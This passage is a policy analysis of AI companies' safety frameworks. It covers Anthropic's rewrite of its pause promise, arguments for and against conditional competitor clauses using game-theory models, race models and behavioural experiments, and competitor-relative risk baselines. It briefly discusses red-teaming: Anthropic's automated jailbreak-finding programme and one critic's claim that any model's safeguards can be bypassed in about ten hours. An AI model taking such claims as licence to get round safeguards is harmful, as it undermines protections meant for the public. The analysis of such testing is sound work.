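Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If a company made the promise mainly to look good, he expects it to have little effect until keeping it requires a sacrifice, and the company to abandon it then. If the company sincerely cares about safety, its leaders will still have to decide whether to stop at a time when stopping looks to them like a mistake, and they can rewrite the policy. On this view, outsiders should never have given the promise much weight.

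The argument depends on how likely the firm is to keep each promise, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm under racing pressure would provide safeguards worth 40 points if it made no promise or broke one. It could promise 100 whatever its rivals do, or it could promise 55, a level it could sustain. If it has a 10% chance of keeping the strict promise and a 90% chance of keeping the modest one, the strict promise yields 46 on average and the modest one 53.5. But the strict promise does better if the chance of the firm keeping it is above 22.5%. Defenders of the modest promise therefore have to show that a firm would very probably break a demanding one, not just that it might.

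Some informed outsiders did doubt that Anthropic could keep its promise. Habryka, commenting on Karnofsky's post, recalled telling people repeatedly that no AI company could secure itself against state-backed hackers, and that they should expect Anthropic to change the requirement before it had to meet it. Most of the Anthropic employees he talked to dismissed this. He was right about what would happen, which supports the defenders' account of the facts. But his experience also suggests that the people who trusted the company most, including some of its own staff, doubted the promise least and were the ones it misled. This seems to be a good reason for a company to state its conditions prominently, even if doing so makes no difference to its safeguards.

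Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause when it fell short, but fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its escape clause to carry on, which would reward it for understating the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else, which is the option they prefer. But they think Anthropic could have bound itself to more than it did. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its published safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These measures would have required little of Anthropic, and its rivals' behaviour would not have made them hard to keep. The reasons for dropping the pause promise do not explain why Anthropic left them out.

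Anthropic could also have left the old text alone until it needed the exception. Karnofsky says this would not have been obviously wrong, but he objected that staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody, so other developers would learn they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed a developer to continue only if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggested a shorter exception, under which a company might stop following its commitments if someone who ignored them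 was close to building more capable models. Defenders can fairly say that an exception for reckless rivals was part of the idea from the start, but to use METR's version, a company would have had to make a very embarrassing admission. Karnofsky now says he would tone down the language about that admission, because he no longer expects the evidence of danger to be clear enough at the time.

The obvious objection is that a firm can always claim that keeping its promise would do it too much harm. Outsiders can't easily check this, and a firm that has announced how much harm it will accept has less reason to find out whether it could withstand more. The firm's own actions also affect the 10% in the example. A company raises the chance of keeping a promise by staking its reputation on it, hiring people who believe in it and planning around it, and lowers the chance by explaining in advance why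 it might break it.

The appeal to RAND does not fully answer this objection. A promise to reach a level of security is worthless if outside experts say that level is out of reach. But Anthropic had promised either to have adequate protections in place or to stop, and it could always keep that promise by stopping. The defenders need to show that stopping unilaterally would be worse for the world than carrying on.

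### Who leads if the careful firms stop

Anthropic's main argument on this point is that if a careful company pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its best means of improving matters, because it no longer has the most advanced models to study, and governments and competitors have less reason to listen to it.

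Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standard that others have to meet by building AI responsibly. In October 2026 he defended the strategy at length in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine complaints about the company, including the rewrite of its safety framework. Amodei wrote that the strategy works much better for a company at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

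There is decent evidence that other companies copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Some have also installed filters like Anthropic's against requests related to biological weapons. But these steps were fairly easy for the companies to take, so they don't show that the companies would copy a measure that lost them a large part of their market. It is also hard to say how many would have published a framework anyway as governments began asking for one.

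Karnofsky adds that a pause might not be the credible signal of danger that critics have in mind. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but can't persuade others that it is high. He thinks a company that stopped then would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader of a race is the most believable one to propose a draw, because others will suspect a losing company of wanting everyone to stop for selfish reasons.

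Lovely's complaint that such a company can never decide to stop applies to this argument from influence. As AI becomes more dangerous, it matters more that a careful company is in front, so the argument for carrying on gets stronger. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that matter better, but the remark is close to what his strategy implies.

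A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a related problem, which is that a company is careful only as long as it acts carefully. If a careful developer speeds up to keep pace with a careless one, at some point it can no longer be called careful, and there is then no benefit to having it in the lead.

To decide when to stop, Anthropic would have to compare how much its presence at the frontier lowers the chance of a catastrophe with how much it raises it. Suppose its research and its influence on others lower the chance by two percentage points, while its models and the extra speed it adds to the race raise it by one. Anthropic should then continue, but it should stop if the increase rises to three points. The argument from influence covers only the reduction. Karnofsky does not estimate either effect in his post, and both would be very hard to estimate.

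He accepts that pausing alone could be the right decision in some future circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them. He also would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative. But he rejects committing to a pause in advance, because the right decision would depend on the politics of the moment and on which evidence other people found convincing, and he has very little confidence that he could write down good conditions now. This position is reasonable for someone who trusts the company's leaders, but for everyone else a stopping point in a private document is not much different from none.

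Amodei's record of sacrifices also complicates the argument. He told Calvin that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, quotes him saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He offered the delay as evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of money, and it is some evidence of that. But Anthropic was still at the frontier afterwards, so a company can apparently give up months of its lead without losing its influence. That makes it harder to argue that any promise to wait would have been ruinous.

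### Pressure on the people who assess the risk

Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been obliged to stop if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its protections would be strong enough in time. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

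The pressure matters because the evidence is often ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so the company can't argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, there are more powerful models. When the evidence permits two conclusions and one of them could stop the company's work, even an honest person can lean towards the other.

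Karnofsky's testimony carries some weight because it embarrasses his employer. But it also supports a change he had spent a year promoting, and he describes pressure without giving an example of a judgment it changed. The claim that strict promises distort assessments is plausible and fits what is known about incentives, but the direct evidence for it is one insider's impression.

Karnofsky has more specific evidence that strict requirements can misdirect effort. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on stopping the theft of its model files, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a good bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. The goals for the next level of security were so distant that staff seemed to be left with either trying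 long shots that would probably fail or making gradual improvements and hoping that the requirement did not apply soon.

His remedy is to set ambitious but achievable goals. He compares this to running a race, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

There is now one result to judge this by. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them combined. The goal covered only its filters for chemical and biological weapons, and the company had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the reward programmes it had run for its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal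 complete on 6 October. So the company finished a real research project early without any threat of having to stop. But it also chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to give up any revenue. The outcome of a goal that turns out to be expensive would be more informative.

Critics can reply that the old promise was worth making because it was hard to keep. Karnofsky himself thinks that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects without something much like the old policy. Researchers prioritized the filters that block dangerous requests largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into the company's products, and others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and ensure that partners selling the models used the same protections. Many of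 these people were busy with other work, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A company that had promised only what seemed easy at the start might never have attempted this.

Karnofsky answers that people acted because everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support, not because of the threat of stopping. Anyone who got in the way could expect an argument. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will continue to work, though he concedes that they are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models, and he calls the overall effect an open question. Habryka doubts that there was much success to explain. He thinks a determined person can get past the safeguards of essentially any model in about ten hours, although he says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

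A deeper problem with the argument about distorted judgment is that people put pressure on an assessor only if the assessor's findings matter. If Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on, its staff can be more honest about the risk, but their honesty also has less effect. Anthropic could instead have dealt with the pressure by keeping the consequences and letting someone outside the company make the finding. Karnofsky favours outside review, but he regards it as experimental and worries that a company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer.

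The rewrite has not entirely removed the pressure on Anthropic to find that its models are not highly capable, because its remaining duties to delay apply only to highly capable models.

### Telling governments that one firm cannot do this alone

A legislator who believes that AI companies have already bound themselves to stop when their models become too dangerous has less reason to pass a law requiring it. The defenders hope that openly admitting companies are not bound in this way will make such a law more likely. Anthropic now publishes how its own practices differ from what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly in the hope of better policy. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down on its own without some involvement from regulators.

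Karnofsky is less sure of this argument than of the others. Regulators might conclude from the rewrite that companies cannot keep the risk low without their help, or that the companies' safety statements are empty and no basis for a law. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true. He sees little value in keeping regulators from noticing that companies were not going to pause alone, and he writes that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

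One reader complained that such an important sentence appeared two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Williams and Freund make the same criticism more formally. If Anthropic believes that only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for it, and in early 2026 they found that it was doing less than that belief implies. Another reader thought Karnofsky was too pessimistic about existing law, because the European Union's code of practice already has companies go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

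Anthropic's later record on this is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key part in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In September 2026 he called for a slower race and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them. But the company had also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than the main alternative in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

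A company that admits voluntary promises are not enough is most persuasive when it also asks for rules that would bind it. Anthropic has done this to some extent, though people who follow its lobbying closely disagree about how much. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's clause because OpenAI presents it as an adjustment to changed risks, not as a reason for governments to step in.

### What should happen if the defenders are right

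If conditional promises are more credible, we would expect companies to keep them. Anthropic would publish its risk reports on time and match careful competitors whenever the conditions for doing so arise, and OpenAI would announce any loosening before it happens. Failing to do so would weaken the case for conditional promises more than a broken pause promise does, because the companies chose these promises as ones they could keep. If a company can't keep even those, stating its conditions honestly has not made it more reliable.

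With an honest condition, companies should also disclose more, including facts that make them look bad. Karnofsky expects writing honestly about risk to be easier now that a bad finding no longer has consequences he considers excessive. If he is right, Anthropic's reports should sometimes describe a level of risk that its staff would previously have felt pressure to argue down. A series of reassuring reports would be harder to interpret, because the risk might really be low.

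Careful companies should do more than their written minimum when they have room to. The four-month wait for Mythos fits this, and so does the pause in general releases of new frontier models that Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But these cases are a weak test, because a company that hadn't held back could have said that it wasn't able to. A better test would be whether a company still holds back when its lead is small.

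Both defenders and critics predict that no company's safety framework will lead it to take a long pause alone, so the absence of such a pause is little evidence for either side. If a company did take one, that would count against Mowshowitz, but it would also mean Karnofsky had been too pessimistic about what a demanding promise can achieve.

Finally, companies should tighten their safeguards when their rivals do. Karnofsky once hoped that companies would compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects that some will do good work because their staff believe in it, and that others will come under pressure to match the parts outsiders can see. He puts little faith in Anthropic's matching clauses, which he says are meant to signal intentions and have fairly small advantages and disadvantages. He thinks Anthropic knows too little about its competitors' protections to promise much more.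 His view therefore doesn't depend on those clauses taking effect, but it would count against him if a rival adopted a clearly better protection at a similar cost and Anthropic did nothing, or if Anthropic kept publishing detailed reports for several years and no other company felt any need to do the same.

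## Whether a conditional promise can change what rivals do

Williams and Freund thought a pause under Anthropic's old promise might have moved other developers to act. Karnofsky expects competitors would have carried on and found it easier to raise money. They disagree about whether a rival that is sure the others are holding back would hold back too or take the chance to get ahead.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard model for each expectation. In both models, two firms each choose either to hold back, which means maintaining safeguards that slow them down, or to race. The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists Firm A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

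### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

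| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a firm that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a reckless leader is likely to cause a disaster that ruins the leader too. Each firm now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The firms can still get stuck racing, because neither gains by stopping alone.

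*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a rule for when a firm should hold back rather than race, based on p, the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the firm should hold back if p is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is still worth 3p, but racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

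Trust is one of five factors that Askell and colleagues think make cooperation more likely. The others are a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. In the assurance game above, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 would reduce the trust a firm needs from 50% to 33%. In the dilemma, the most direct remedy is to shrink the reward for racing alone, for example with fines.

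It is hard to tell which game AI developers are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, since holding back alone gives the worst payoff in each. The games differ in how a firm would act if its rivals did hold back.

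*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken at face value, their answers mean that both men think they are in an assurance game. However, the answers are weak evidence of this, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers everyone stopping to everyone racing and would have reason to say the same.

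Whether people think rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game probably depends on how dangerous they think racing is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it races alone and 1.0 if both race. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, and they assume a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country races. If that chance were above 34%, the same formula would give a country less than 2.5 for racing alone, and the countries would be in an assurance game. The paper has no evidence for several of its payoffs, so 34% means little as an estimate, but the model shows how people could disagree about the game only because they disagree about the danger.

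Countries also have less reason to take risks to win a race if they would lose little by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, models this with a separate term for how much better it is to win a safe race than to lose one.

### What each promise achieves

Suppose A makes a promise it cannot break, and B believes it. A could promise to hold back regardless of what B does, which is a unilateral commitment. It could also say "we will if you will", as in a matching clause, or "we will unless you won't", as in a loosening clause. The table shows the payoffs of each promise when A can see what B does and when it can't.

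| A's promise | Dilemma, B visible | Dilemma, B hidden | Assurance, B visible | Assurance, B hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
| "We will whatever you do" | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| "We will if you will" | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |
| "We will unless you won't" | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In the assurance game, a unilateral commitment by A is enough to give B a reason to hold back. Once B knows that A will hold back, B gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. In the dilemma, the same commitment lets B race alone and get 4, while A gets nothing.

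A conditional promise works in the dilemma because B can no longer race while A holds back. A matches whatever B does, so B gets 1 if it races and 3 if it holds back. B therefore holds back out of pure self-interest, even if the firms never deal with each other again. This is the best theoretical argument for competitor clauses.

The two conditional promises have the same effect when A can see what B is doing. When A can't, only "we will unless you won't" still restrains A. That is better in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it exposes A to a rival that races in secret. A loosening clause such as OpenAI's carries this risk.

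The wording also matters if both firms make the same promise. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to matching the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, because either outcome satisfies both promises. Two firms that say "we will unless you won't" could also both race without breaking their word. But they start by holding back, and neither has an excuse to race until the other does, whereas two firms that say "we will if you will" may each wait for the other to begin holding back.

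### Promises that depend on other promises

Kalai and colleagues credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a player can gain by limiting its own options. They give the example of a player who sends an agent with instructions that nobody can reverse. A conditional promise is harder to set up, because each side's action may depend on the other's. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

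The paper avoids this problem by making each promise depend on the other side's promise rather than on the resulting action. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive only towards tough ones. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. If one spouse switched to a tough lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer would be aggressive too.

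The paper's main theorem applies to any two-player game with a finite number of choices. In such a game, suitable conditional commitments can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. But they do not guarantee a good result. Both spouses hiring tough lawyers is also stable, because neither gains by switching alone. According to the paper, these commitments are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life.

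The nearest real counterpart is probably a contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed it. Kalai and colleagues imagine an office full of possible contracts, where a deal happens only if the buyer and seller pick the same one. Nonbinding talk beforehand makes a match fairly likely. AI developers have not set up their clauses this way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses depend on competitors' safeguards and safety arguments, and neither company promises to hold back alongside any firm that adopts the same clause.

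The lawyers' arrangement works because they know each other's type, they reliably do what their clients hired them to do, and there are only two of them. A competitor clause needs a condition that developers can observe, a binding promise, and few enough rivals that all are likely to comply.

### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

Suppose A has promised to hold back if B does, and B has now irreversibly held back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 4 by breaking it. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because making it is A's best choice now, but keeping it will not be A's best choice later. If B foresees this, it will not believe the promise, and both firms will race. The promise becomes credible if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the 1 that A would gain.

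A firm that breaks its promise could face a court penalty, lose money deposited with a third party, see staff resign, or damage its reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A safety framework that the developer can rewrite is at most a costly signal.

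Making a promise conditional can reduce the penalty needed to enforce it. Suppose falling behind would be ruinous, so that holding back alone has a payoff of −2 instead of 0. If its rival raced, a firm with a unilateral commitment would then gain 3 by breaking its word, so only a penalty above 3 would stop it. A firm with a conditional promise would be free to race in that case. It could break its promise only when its rival held back, and the gain from doing so would still be 1. A given amount of public anger might therefore hold a firm to a conditional promise but not to a unilateral one.

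This supports the defenders' claim that honest conditions are more credible, but only for clauses with a clear condition. If the condition is vague, the firm can deny that it has broken its promise, and the penalty shrinks. OpenAI's "comparable safeguards" and Anthropic's "strong evidence" are both vague enough to allow that denial.

In the assurance game, A needs no penalty to keep its word, because once B has held back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. An unenforced statement can therefore help. If B thought A was 40% likely to hold back, and a public statement raised this to 60%, B would hold back too, because the probability would now be above the 50% B needs. In the dilemma, the same statement wouldn't change B's choice, because B races however much it trusts A. Even in the assurance game, B should be a little sceptical, since A benefits from B's restraint whether or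 not A means what it says.

Repeated dealings can deter cheating as a formal penalty would. Suppose the firms play the dilemma many times, each holding back until the other races and then racing forever after. A firm that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it will keep its word if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If it could cheat for two rounds before its rival noticed, it would have to value each round at least 58% as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues think repetition makes cooperation easier in general, but they note that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a one-time game.

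For a conditional promise to change what rivals do, they must believe the firm's threat to race as well as its promise to hold back. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the threat to resume racing is credible only if a contested race is better for a country than continuing to wait. A company that believes a race will probably end in catastrophe may prefer to wait even when its rival doesn't. If the rival knows this, it can ignore the threat. Conditional promises may therefore be least effective when they come from the companies most worried about the danger.

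### When every rival has to comply

In a race with only two players, a firm has to trust just one rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China, and lists the two-player assumption as a limitation because companies and smaller states may be racing too.

The chance that every rival is careful falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each is careful with a probability of 90%, rather than the 80% in the earlier example, and again assume independence. The chance that all n rivals are careful is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five rivals and 35% for ten. For all five to be careful 90% of the time, each would have to be careful about 98% of the time.

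This can destroy cooperation even in an assurance game. Suppose a firm is 90% sure of each rival, and one racing rival reduces a careful firm's payoff to 0, with the other payoffs unchanged. With six rivals, the firm is 53% confident that all of them will hold back, which is just enough for it to hold back too. With seven, its confidence falls to 48%, and it races. The other firms can do the same calculation, so its confidence in them should then fall further.

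A clause could allow for exceptions, for example by requiring a firm to hold back whenever at least four of its five rivals do. That condition would be met 92% of the time. Such a clause makes sense only if one careless developer cannot cause most of the harm or take most of the market.

A clause that depends on all rivals also gives each one less reason to be careful. With five rivals, each can trigger Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors only if the other four are already careful. If each of those four is independently careful with probability 0.9, the chance that all four are is 66%, and if the probability is 0.5, the chance is 6%. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, because after one developer has triggered it, a second developer's carelessness changes much less. Both clauses therefore influence rivals least when careless rivals are common.

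### What models of AI races add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, also found that more competitors usually mean more danger. In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

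When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams and enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

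In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with the same settings, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. Competitor clauses also require developers to find out about each other, but the result may not carry over to firms that can see a rival's restraint and reward it. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but not how careful, and they choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's choice.

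*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other by changing speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research.

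In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing, much like in an assurance game. Above 1, pacing can last but unconditional racing cannot. At a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down for its rival ends up permanently safe if the rival then joins it in pacing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along.

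In the lowest range, the risk to the firms' own profits is so small that both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even if the risk to everyone else is large. This fits neither of the two standard games. No promise between the firms would help, because both prefer racing together, so outsiders would have to change the payoffs.

In the model, secrecy can also turn the firms' choice into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a firm can develop more capable models internally for some time before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, if the risk never gets too high, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain limit. Both firms still prefer pacing together, but each now gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working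 inside the companies, such as staff from METR, could shorten the delay.

In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. If firms take a fairly short time to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Anthropic's requirement of strong evidence about its competitors could have the same effect if several developers adopted it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Greater transparency therefore may not help unless it makes detection very fast.

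### How people respond in experiments

Firms are run by people, who do not always choose the option that pays them most. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested this with 44 students in Zurich, using a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members. If all four contributed everything, each received 32. A student who contributed nothing while the others gave everything received 44, and contributing nothing paid best whatever the others did.

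Each student filled in a table listing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members. One randomly chosen student in each group then had to contribute real money according to their table. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing in every case. Another 14% gave more until the others were contributing about half their tokens, and gave less beyond that point. Many people therefore behave as if they were in an assurance game even when the payoffs make it a dilemma. However, only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly, and most of the other conditional cooperators tended to give somewhat less than the rest of their group. Fischbacher and colleagues expect this to make contributions spiral downwards over repeated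 rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter's *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) later attributed the decline of cooperation mainly to this kind of imperfect matching. Critics who fear that firms will gradually weaken their safeguards in response to each other can point to a similar pattern in these experiments.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment closer to AI development. They paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

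Players chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60% and 90%. Their opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns need confirmation because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

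Fernández Domingos and Han then modelled players who respond to their opponent's last move. Two players who copy each other will keep acting safely if both begin that way, but will also keep acting unsafely if both begin unsafely. This is a good reason to prefer a clause that starts from restraint. But nobody in either experiment could make a promise, so the results show how people react to each other's conduct and are only weak evidence of how they react to a written clause.

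### The game each side assumes

Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic's retreat will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices. This can happen only if some of them would have held back if they had expected Anthropic to, so he is assuming an assurance game, at least for those companies. Williams and Freund assume the same when they suggest that a pause might have influenced other companies.

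Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals take advantage of a careful company. Yet Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying its good practices, which they would not do in a prisoner's dilemma unless they had another incentive. The defenders seem to assume different games for different measures, which is reasonable because a company gains little by being the only one without a published framework but might gain a great deal by being the only one that doesn't pause.

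For measures that take little effort, such as publishing a framework, a competitor clause is mostly unnecessary, because a unilateral commitment works just as well and doesn't require checking on rivals. For a long pause, a conditional promise could in principle succeed where a unilateral one would fail. But OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their clauses, and neither has an agreed way to check what its rivals are doing. If developers are in an assurance game, as critics argue, the clauses sacrifice some trust for no good reason. The clauses are also too weak to solve the prisoner's dilemma that defenders say a pause would create.

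## Whether a rival's unsafe release makes one's own less harmful

A developer can defend a loosening clause by arguing that once a rival has released a dangerous system with weak safeguards, people can use that system to do the same harm, so a careful firm adds little harm by lowering its own safeguards. This argument doesn't require the clause to change what rivals do. Anthropic relied on it in its policy until the 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI still relies on it.

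Before the rewrite, Williams and Freund had examined the argument with three colleagues at GovAI. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), they call it intuitively reasonable but find that it holds only under certain conditions, which vary by type of risk. The argument is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways nobody can stop.

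### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline the firm uses. The baseline could be what people can do unaided, the AI models of some past year, the firm's own previous model, or a competitor's current model. Of these, only the competitor's current model becomes more dangerous when the competitor is careless.

The idea of marginal risk spread in AI partly through a debate about open models, whose files anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk these models add to what people could already do with existing technology. The question is sensible because a model that only repeats what a web search would find doesn't make anyone more dangerous. In 2025, Michael Chen and Jide Alaga distinguished the possible baselines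 for measuring this added risk in a workshop paper, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

Williams and colleagues object specifically to using competitors as the baseline. They found that by October 2025 at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks did this explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Other industries seldom do. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulation does use a comparison, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The nearest parallel they found is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the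 same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict outside oversight, which AI developers mostly lack.

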